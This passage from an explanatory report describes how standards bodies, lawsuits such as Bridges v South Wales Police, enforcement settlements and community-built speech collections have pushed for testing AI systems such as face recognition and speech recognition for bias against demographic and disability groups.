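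Such a document is valuable because a reviewer can question every line. A developer that had never thought about people crossing away from a crosswalk would have struggled to write a convincing case for driving in Tempe. The approach also suits failure cases that are hard to test on a track.

But a developer can follow UL 4600 without reaching any particular result for wheelchair users. Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and that it doesn't cover testing on public roads. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. In the example above, the developer decides whether 60 volunteers are enough. UL 4600 can bring a failure case to level 1 (acknowledged), and perhaps to level 2 if the developer measures it and publishes the result. It goes further only if a regulator, city or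 customer asks to see the safety case and refuses a vehicle whose evidence is poor.

The panel responsible for UL 4600 can revise it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists new material on approaching, entering and leaving a vehicle, which matters to disabled passengers. A group could use the next revision to ask for evidence about people outside the vehicle, broken down by mobility aid, clothing and skin tone. Anyone can read the standard free online after registering, so a group needs little besides time to prepare a proposal.

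### Canadian and European standards for AI

Standards bodies have also started to write general rules for AI. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal organisation, has developed CAN-ASC-6.2, a standard on accessible and equitable AI systems. Under the law that created it, most of the organisation's directors should, as far as possible, be disabled people. Few other standards bodies have disabled people deciding what to work on.

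The organisation's standards are voluntary unless the government makes them part of a regulation or a buyer puts them in a contract. A Canadian hospital or government department could therefore require its suppliers to follow CAN-ASC-6.2. The contract should name the test results the supplier must provide, because a general promise of equitable treatment is hard to check.

In Europe, standards will have more legal weight. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical details. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it would then have to show that its method was good enough.

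National standards bodies vote on these texts, as they do at ISO. European consumer groups and other public-interest organisations can take part and comment on drafts, and some receive EU money to do so, but they can't vote. Disability organisations can take part in the same way or send an expert through a national body. Evidence that any of these groups influenced a text would have to come from comparing the drafts before and after their comments, not from their participation alone.

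Disability organisations, including the European Disability Forum, campaigned for accessibility in the AI Act, and the Act requires high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules. Those rules mostly cover whether disabled people can operate a product, such as whether a blind applicant can complete an online job assessment with a screen reader. The same assessment could be accessible and still give low scores to applicants who stammer. Groups working on the European standards therefore need to ask for accuracy tests with disabled people as well as accessible design, and for a limit on how much worse the results may be for disabled people than for other people.

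## Using lawsuits and enforcement orders

An organisation without a vote on a European standard can still take an authority or a company to court if it can point to a law the defendant has broken. Unlike a rating programme, a judge can compel people to act. In the best-documented case, against South Wales Police, the judges didn't order any testing, but the force later took part in the kind of test the judges had found missing.

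### Edward Bridges and the equality duty

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and NEC's NeoFace Watch software compared each face with a watchlist that usually held 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he asked the courts to rule that the police were acting unlawfully. He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

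The Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* covers privacy and data protection as well as equality. The equality claim rested on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty applies to race, sex, age and disability, among other characteristics. Parliament created the original version of the duty after the 1999 inquiry into how police had handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager.

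The duty covers how an authority makes a decision but doesn't dictate the result. An authority must consider how a policy could affect different groups before adopting it, and keep doing so afterwards. If it lacks the information to do this, it must take reasonable steps to get it. It can't delegate the duty to a supplier.

The lower court had rejected the equality claim partly because there was no evidence that the software was biased. The appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such problems. They found a breach because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

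The British duty requires the authority to look for the data itself, whereas NHTSA had left it to people worried about skin tone to supply it.

### Why the force's own evidence fell short

The force relied on a review of 290 alerts by Dominic Edgell, one of its constables. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the people wrongly flagged were "white north European". Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

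The judges pointed out that nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. The percentages imply that about three of the 208 false alerts involved people from other ethnic groups. Their false alert rate was about an eighth of the rate for white people if they made up 10% of the crowd, but almost three times as high as the rate for white people if they made up only 0.5%.

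The difference between women and men also deserved more attention. For women, 82% of alerts were false, compared with 66% for men. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the alerts were independent, but they weren't, because a number of the women's false alerts mainly involved two people on the watchlist whose faces the software matched unusually often.

To protect privacy, the force deleted the data of people who didn't match, so it couldn't reconstruct the crowd. The judges accepted this but said the software still needed testing.

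Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, said that the training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Without access to the data, Anil Jain, a computer scientist giving evidence for Bridges, couldn't say whether the software was biased. That secrecy would have defeated the claimant in many lawsuits, but here it counted against the police, because they had a duty to find out whether the software was biased and had accepted a product they couldn't check.

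The force also argued that officers reviewed each match before approaching anyone. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that the force couldn't learn from human review whether its software was biased.

Despite this, the only remedy was a declaration that the force had broken the law, in wording the police had proposed. The judges merely hoped that forces would do "everything reasonable" to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias.

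### Tests in London and Cardiff

A year after the judgment, the Home Office (the British interior ministry) gave London's Metropolitan Police money to test face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, won the contract to test the software for both the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. Mansfield (2023) describes in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* how the NPL worked around the problem of the unknown crowd.

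The laboratory recruited about 400 people, mainly actors and police cadets, who reported their own ethnicity, gender and age. They walked past police cameras during five real deployments in July and August 2022, and staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge on every pass. The laboratory later replayed the video against a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and three broad ethnic groups. The badge scans showed who had walked past and how often, so the laboratory could calculate error rates without identifying members of the public.

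The table shows the results at three match thresholds, using the software's standard face-detection settings. The last three columns count volunteers whom the software wrongly matched with someone in the 178,000.

| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | Asian volunteers wrongly matched | Black volunteers wrongly matched | White volunteers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
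| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the gap between ethnic groups was statistically significant. Mansfield recommended 0.6 or higher, where false matches were rare. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and slightly adjusted settings, the software would recognise 89% of the people it was looking for and give a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

Mansfield judged the system "equitable" at 0.6 because the differences between ethnic groups and between men and women weren't statistically significant. But the evidence for equality is weaker than "equitable" implies. The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from zero to about 14 percentage points.

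With the adjusted settings, the software wrongly matched seven volunteers at 0.6, four of them Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 1.5%. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence of bias, because it uses the most striking comparison, chosen after the results were known. Still, seven people are too few to show that a system treats everyone alike.

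The laboratory also tested retrospective searches, in which police compare a still picture of an unknown person with stored photographs. When the person's photograph was in the database, the right person came first in every search. The police reported no demographic variation, which was true of the error they had chosen to measure. When the person was absent from the database, the software gave a score of 0.56 or more to wrong matches for 17 volunteers, 11 of whom were Black.

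### How much credit the judgment deserves

There is good circumstantial evidence that *Bridges* led to these tests. They came after the ruling, the police force that lost the case took part, and the software came from the same company. The laboratory also provided the independent check that the judges had found missing.

But no decision-maker has confirmed that the judgment led to the testing. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police account of why they tested, uses the Equality Act's language of protected characteristics, such as race, age and sex, but doesn't mention the case. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) describes the tests as a response to calls from civil society groups, community leaders and policymakers. The judgment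 was probably one cause of the testing, alongside years of campaigning.

Some campaigners didn't welcome the result. The privacy group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the report confirmed significant race and sex biases, and it objected to live face recognition as mass surveillance however well the software performed. A test suite can be unwelcome to people with that objection, because a good result makes the technology easier to defend.

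The laboratory kept the volunteers' photographs, with their consent, so that it could test other products on the same people. It has since tested the search tool in the Police National Database, a proposed replacement for that tool, and a live system from another company, Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Measurement by group is therefore now close to level 3 (routine) on the scale of uptake.

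### The police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, using software from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned a test of this software in winter 2023, and this time the laboratory examined false matches properly.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports two kinds of search against about 180,000 photographs. In one, the person's photograph was in the database, and the laboratory recorded how often the software found it. In the other, the person's photograph was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false.

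| Threshold | Right person found | False match: Black women | Asian women | White women | Black men | Asian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 20.9% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 48.0% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8.4% |

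Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That figure comes from the 0.80 row and is imprecise, because the White women's rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false match in 800 searches. One more false match would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is better established, at between 5% and 15%.

The ratio is also a poor guide to harm. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio falls from about 100 to about 5, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. A police force could therefore report a smaller ratio by lowering the threshold, even though it would falsely match many more people in every group.

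Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found the right person in 99% of searches for Asian men and only 83% of searches for Black men. Such misses cause a different harm from false matches, and it falls partly on victims of crime.

A false match mostly threatens people whose photographs are already in the database, because one of them may become a suspect. The person falsely matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated what would happen if each group were searched for in proportion to its share of police arrests. Black women make up about 1% of arrests, but they would be 9% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. The 9% isn't an estimate of what happens in practice, because the test database had equal numbers from each group and the real one doesn't.

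Other differences suggest more errors in real use. The actual database is about a hundred times as large as the test database. The test photographs were generally clear, while police often search with CCTV images.

### The argument over the threshold

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe what happened next.

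The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and one document described the search as "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

The drop from 56% to 14% includes wrong matches as well as right ones, so it can't be used to work out how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only seven points. Many of the matches that disappeared may have been false, or poor CCTV pictures may have produced correct matches with scores too low for the higher threshold. The council could have found out by rerunning past searches in which police later confirmed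 the person's identity, using both thresholds.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test results, gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold was probably no higher than 0.80, where about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match. The Home Office described this as a problem "in a limited set of circumstances".

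The reversal shows how little the equality duty guarantees. Under *Bridges*, an authority that has seriously considered the effect on different groups may decide how much weight to give it. So the duty can force the police to measure a gap, but they may then be able to accept it. They would still have to show that they had considered the effect properly, and other discrimination laws restrict outcomes. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

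Outsiders could not easily have challenged the decision at the time, because the findings stayed private until December 2025, 21 months after the Home Office first saw them. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't know about them. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

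### Britain in late 2026

In 2025 the Home Office defended the searches mainly by saying that trained staff check every match and that investigators look for other evidence before acting. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

Inspectors have since found weaknesses in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches. The inspectors also reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

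In 2025 the Home Office expected to introduce new search software during 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now says that forces can start using it in 2027. The department describes the software as free of bias, but its 2025 summary said only that the software "can be used at settings" with no significant variation. The NeoFace and Cognitec tests both show that results depend heavily on the setting, so publishing the chosen threshold would be more informative than the department's assurance.

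The government also plans a law that would require rigorous, independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The law would make testing compulsory, whereas the equality duty leaves it to each authority's judgment. The announcement doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so the law may require the technology to be tested but not to pass. It also doesn't mention disability, which the equality duty covers. People with facial differences have good reason to press for its inclusion while ministers are still writing the law.

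Some police forces may act without being ordered to. Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). This is much quicker than a lawsuit, but it depends on a force looking for the problem.

### American orders and settlements

US federal law has no general equivalent of the British equality duty, so American cases rely on other laws. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The Commission alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, disproportionately in areas with large Black or Asian populations, and that Rite Aid hadn't checked its accuracy before using it.

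The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years. If it later introduced a similar biometric system, it would have to assess the risk of errors before using the system and every year afterwards, including whether errors disproportionately affected people of a particular race, sex, age or disability. As written, this is a better testing requirement than anything in *Bridges*, and one of the few to mention disability. But it applied only if Rite Aid used such a system again, and the company closed its last shops in October 2025, with three years of the ban left.

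Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him with a picture of a watch thief. Under his 2024 settlement with the city, police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, or put a person in a photo line-up without other evidence linking them to the crime. The city also agreed to review past cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

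The Detroit settlement restricts what police do with a match but doesn't change the software's error rates. It may still be the more useful remedy for someone like Williams, because it immediately reduces the harm from a false match, whatever caused the error. But it doesn't produce a figure that could show whether a later version of the software was better or worse for Black people.

The US government's 2022 settlement with Facebook's owner, Meta, had the strongest measurement requirements. The government alleged that Facebook's software discriminated in deciding who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who see it. If half the eligible audience are women but 65% of the people shown the ad are, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the system changes who sees the ad afterwards to reduce it.

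The parties then agreed on targets for the larger housing advertisements. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10 points for about 92% of them when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer would check Meta's regular reports. The agreement amounts to level 4 on the scale of uptake because it combines a repeated measurement with a pass mark. But it was due to end in June 2026, and it did not cover disability or most of Facebook's other advertising.

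| Case | Testing by group | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridges*, 2020 | Not ordered, but the police commissioned it later | Three further products tested since |
| Meta, 2022 | Required, with targets for sex and estimated race | Regular reports until June 2026 |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Required only if the company used a similar system again | Before use, then yearly |
| Williams, 2024 | Not required | One review of past cases |

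Meta's settlement probably went further because the company's software couldn't correct an audience without first calculating who was missing from it. A group negotiating a settlement could seek similar terms, under which the company needs the subgroup result to meet its obligations.

### A job interview in Colorado

A deaf Indigenous woman, identified as D.K., had a harder case to prove. She worked for the software company Intuit and applied for a promotion that involved a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed in March 2025, Intuit refused her request for human captioning and then denied her the promotion. The feedback advised her to practise "active listening".

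The complaint, filed with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleged that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and speakers of non-standard English. Intuit denied discriminating, and HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI-based assessment for this interview. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the software had scored D.K. at all, which had to be settled before they could argue about error rates. An applicant usually can't settle that question without the companies' records.

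Even with the records, one interview can't establish an error rate for deaf speakers. Her lawyers could use published studies of similar software, but the companies could answer that their version was different. It is easier to prove that an employer refused captioning, because that was a single decision. A claim may therefore succeed on that ground without leading to any test of the software.

Confidentiality can also hide the result from others. Federal law prevents the commission from publishing complaints while it investigates them or tries to reach a settlement. If an employer pays a deaf applicant to settle and both agree to keep the complaint confidential, other deaf applicants won't learn about the problem with the software.

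Federal enforcement also depends on political priorities. A month after D.K.'s complaint, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Claims about biased software are often of this kind. States can still enforce their own laws, and individuals can still sue.

### Crashes, damages and driverless cars

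People injured by cars usually sue for money. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the company settled with members of her family within two weeks on undisclosed terms. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash that killed Naibel Benavides and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Benavides was standing beside a parked vehicle when a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on crashed and killed her.

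Payments on that scale give carmakers a financial reason to prevent similar crashes, and a trial can make internal documents public. But neither outcome required the company to test its cars with people pushing bicycles or standing at the roadside. A carmaker can respond by improving its software or by rewriting its warnings to drivers, and the public may never learn which.

Claimants can ask for a settlement that requires the manufacturer to run the powered-wheelchair test at night, publish the results and repeat the test after every major software update. The company would probably offer more money to avoid that condition, and an injured person who needs money for care may have to accept. Organisations that bring cases in their own name can more easily hold out for testing, but a court must first accept that they themselves have a right to sue.

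Courts also can't easily set a pass mark where the law has none. In an ordinary negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care toward the person who was hurt, and a company whose car met every official test has a useful defence. Gaps in a test suite can therefore weaken the claims of the people it leaves out. Companies can also use the courts to resist tests, as carmakers did when they sued over the US braking rule.

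British groups may have a better opportunity. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will decide which self-driving vehicles may use the roads, and ministers are subject to the equality duty. Before the first approvals, an organisation of wheelchair users could ask the transport secretary what evidence the department holds on whether these vehicles detect people in wheelchairs. If the department had never asked manufacturers for this evidence, *Bridges* would give the organisation a strong argument that the department should have, and the organisation wouldn't need to prove that a particular car had failed to stop.

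## Tests built by the communities concerned

Speakers of a minority dialect can record themselves, write down what they said and compare it with the software's transcript. This lets them show that the software misunderstands them without a court case or special test facilities. Several groups have made large collections of such recordings, usually with a university's help and sometimes with a company's money. It is harder to get companies to run their products on the recordings and publish the scores.

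### Five companies and two sets of interviews

The most widely cited measurement of this kind concerns African American English. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists recorded for research, and those with white speakers came from a similar collection in California. The researchers cut the interviews into clips averaging 17 seconds and matched them by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 clips from each collection. They scored the software by word error rate, the number of mistakes per word spoken.

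| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five companies | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (lowest) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (highest) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, all five companies | 41% | 21% |
| Women, all five companies | 30% | 17% |
| Share of clips with an error rate above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

Apple's software may have done worst because it transcribed the audio as it played, without access to the rest of the clip. For someone who depends on dictation or captions, the last row matters more than the averages. The average error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers, but their clips were about 14 times as likely to have more than one transcription error for every two words.

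Speech recognisers of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model matched sounds to possible words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues found that the companies' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that Black and white speakers used. Three public language models, probably similar to the companies' own, predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall, although they gave dialect phrases such as "he a pastor" a lower probability than the standard version. The gap in error rates was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical short phrases. The researchers therefore blamed the acoustic models and recommended training them on more African American English.

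Because the phrases were identical, vocabulary and grammar are unlikely to be the main cause, but recording conditions could be. Every Black speaker came from one collection and every white speaker from the other, so a difference in rooms or equipment would look like a difference between the speakers. Within CORAAL, the median error rate was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In a sample of 150 clips, the researchers counted the most features of African American English in Princeville and the fewest in Rochester, which points to dialect as a cause. But *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that recording practices also differed between CORAAL's sites and affected accuracy.

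Dialect probably explains much of the gap, though these interviews can't show exactly how much. A group making new recordings can avoid the problem by recording speakers of both varieties in the same rooms on the same phones.

### Whose transcript is correct

Word error rate also depends on what the human transcriber wrote down, and a transcript tidied into standard English favors software that overwrites the dialect. Suppose someone says "she happy she got the job" and the software writes "she's happy she got the job". Against an exact transcript, one word in six is wrong, so the error rate is 17%. If the transcriber had also written "she's", the software's error rate would be 0%, and software that wrote exactly what the speaker said would get 17%.

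*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared different transcripts of the same African American English recordings. The human transcripts differed by about 10% to 20%, and the speech recognition software's error rate could move by 5% depending on which one counted as correct. Rev, a transcription company, tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions" while preserving the integrity of what the speaker said. That instruction is ambiguous for a dialect with its own grammatical conventions. Even a shift of five percentage points would be less than a third of the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers in the five-company test, so the choice of transcript can't explain most of that gap, though it could easily change which of two competing products looks better.

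A fair test of speech recognition on stuttered speech also has to specify whether the software should transcribe repeated words. If someone says "I, I, I want water" and the software writes all five words, the transcription is exact. But if the reference transcript is "I want water", the two extra words count as errors against a total of three, for an error rate of 67%. A person dictating an email would probably want the repetitions removed, while a person recording an interview about stuttering might want every one kept.

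Tang, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* that crowdworkers without expertise in a disability often label data inconsistently or inaccurately. The researchers worked with people who stutter to write guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. A group with little money can contribute in the same way, since correcting the rules for a reference transcript costs much less than recording hundreds of hours of speech.

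### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, but *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap in error rates between accents shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of eight sets of recordings from four collections. The study tested whether larger models would close the gap without special effort, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each set, it compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English.

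Most of these speakers had learned English as a second language, so the results provide little evidence about African American English. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience. The most dramatic figure, a rise of 65 percentage points in one accent's error rate between consecutive releases, compares OpenAI's Whisper with a later system from Meta that covers more than a thousand languages, not two versions of one product. There is much better evidence that the gap isn't reliably closing than that new versions of the same product widen it.

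*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) measured how two common features of the dialect affected five speech recognition systems, using 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. The features were leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Leaving out the verb did more to raise the error rate for the whole utterance, while dropping the consonant mainly caused errors in the word it belonged to. Where both features occurred, their effects added up, with no clear sign that they made each other worse.

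Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either dialect feature. Someone who saw only the average score could conclude that the dialect problem was disappearing when the software had only improved in other ways. A dialect test should report errors on particular features as well as the overall error rate.

About 38% of the CORAAL utterances in Mojarad and Tang's sample come from interviews recorded in Detroit and Washington between 1966 and 1969. The age of the recordings matters less when researchers compare utterances within the collection, as Mojarad and Tang did, than when a company uses one CORAAL score to measure how well its phone app works today.

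Targeted training data can narrow the gap. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), a Google team used CORAAL and YouTube recordings to build software that detects African American English, then used the speech it found to retrain an American English recogniser. The error rate for the dialect fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English shrank by 38.9%. If the mainstream error rate didn't change, those figures imply that the dialect's error rate started about 25% higher. The change is small for any one speaker. For example, the dialect's error rate might have fallen from 12.5 errors per 100 words to 11.5, against a steady 10 for mainstream speech.

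### Three collections of recordings

Companies that sell voice products can collect a lot of speech from their customers, but little of it is natural African American English. Howard University reports that Black users have learned to change how they speak when they use speech recognition. A company that tested its software only on its customers' recordings would therefore underestimate how often the software fails on natural African American English, because the recordings would mostly contain the speech Black users adopt to avoid errors.

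Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, set out to record the missing speech with Google through Project Elevate Black Voices, which Heldreth (2023) announced in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects speech from disabled people with sponsorship from several technology companies. StammerTalk, a grassroots community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, made its own recordings with the US nonprofit AImpower.org.

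| | Project Elevate Black Voices | Speech Accessibility Project | StammerTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Speakers of African American English in 32 US states | People with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, ALS or a past stroke | Mandarin speakers who stutter |
| Size | About 600 hours | 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people in the current package | 43 hours from 66 people in the public version |
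| Who controls it | Howard owns the recordings and grants licences | The University of Illinois holds the recordings | The community, which created and published it with AImpower.org |
| Who may use it | At first, researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, plus Google | Corporate sponsors, and organisations that sign an agreement | Anyone who accepts the conditions and shares contact details |
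| Company results | No public score | Microsoft announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% | No public score |

The arrangement is unusual because Howard owns the recordings. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reports that Google will use them to improve its existing products, but Google can't decide who else gets them. According to Howard University, the researchers met members of each community they recorded, put references to Black culture into their questions, and wrote guidelines for institutions that use the data. Heldreth cites outside studies in the announcement, which is reasonable evidence that published audits helped bring about the project, although Heldreth also cites Google's own research and had a commercial reason to act.

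Google's developers want the recordings mainly as training data, but a collection stops being a fair test once a company has trained on all of it. Howard could avoid this by keeping back some speakers' recordings. It would have to keep back everything from those speakers, because software trained on 50 sentences from one person will probably do unusually well on a 51st from the same person. A tenth of the collection would give Howard about 60 hours for testing, three times as much audio as the five-company comparison used.

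The Speech Accessibility Project has shared its data more widely, with about 65 organisations using it, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. An organisation that wants the recordings sends a one-page proposal and signs an agreement. The sponsors have also promised to use the data to improve their own speech products, according to the project's *Frequently asked questions*. If a participant withdraws, the project emails everyone who has the recordings and tells them to remove that person's data, according to its *FAQ on using our data*.

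Microsoft's gain of 18% to 60% is the only company result from any of the three collections, and it is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If the gain means fewer errors, 60% could take a speaker from 50 errors per 100 words to 20, which is still a poor transcript, or from 10 to 4. The range suggests that some speakers benefited far more than others. Someone with cerebral palsy who is choosing a phone needs to know each company's error rate for speakers like them, measured on the product it sells.

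At StammerTalk, the community did more of the work itself. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu) describes the community as organising the collection, whereas disabled people are more often only the subjects. According to StammerTalk, two volunteers who stutter made the recordings, which include both natural conversation and voice commands read aloud. People often stutter differently depending on who is listening, so a fluent interviewer might have collected less typical speech. *Our Collective Voices* gives the original size as 50 hours from 72 people. The public version leaves out six of them. *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024) then used the recordings to compare speech recognisers and reported that current models perform poorly for people who stutter.

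Developers can get StammerTalk's recordings faster than Howard's, which makes it easier to test a product but harder to control how else the recordings are used. Tang, Su and Wu interviewed stuttering advocates and surveyed people who stutter about how they want their recordings governed. They propose that the stuttering community lead those decisions.

The separate efforts have started to combine. AImpower.org joined the Illinois project because people who stutter had told it they were frustrated with everyday speech products (Speech Accessibility Project, *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter*, 2025). By May 2026, adults who wanted to contribute stuttered speech could sign up to meet an AImpower.org mentor (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). The partnership gives AImpower.org access to a large project whose sponsors make speech products, and it lets participants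 deal with an organisation that knows stuttering. The project collects a national sample, but residents of Texas, Washington and its home state of Illinois can't take part because of their states' privacy laws.

### Why Te Hiku Media keeps Māori speech under Māori control

All three collections let outside developers have at least some of the recordings. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, does not share its recordings with them. It had recorded elders speaking Māori for decades, and it built its own speech recogniser because transcribing the archive by hand was slow. To get enough speech, it asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

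In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains why it didn't publish this speech. Outsiders have exploited Indigenous knowledge for centuries, often without consent, payment or recognition. Anyone who uploads recordings to a big technology platform may repeat this without noticing. Google's terms, for example, allow the company to create new works from uploaded content, which could include training software that it then sells. Te Hiku prefers the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, to ownership, and looks after the recordings with regard for the speakers, their ancestry and their relationships.

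The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that, under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, contributors keep ownership and users may not apply the tools to discrimination or surveillance. The licence also forbids people to use Te Hiku's transcription tool to build Māori data sets or language models. Without that ban, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts with the tool and train a competing product on the result. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, also opposes open access. It argues that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to use open data, so publishing it mainly helps those who already have the computers and engineers.

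*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes an article that Papa Reo wrote after OpenAI released Whisper, which can transcribe Māori. Papa Reo asked of such systems "where did they get their indigenous data from" and who had given permission. Better accuracy doesn't answer those questions. A group can reasonably want a product to understand its language and still object to how the company achieved that.

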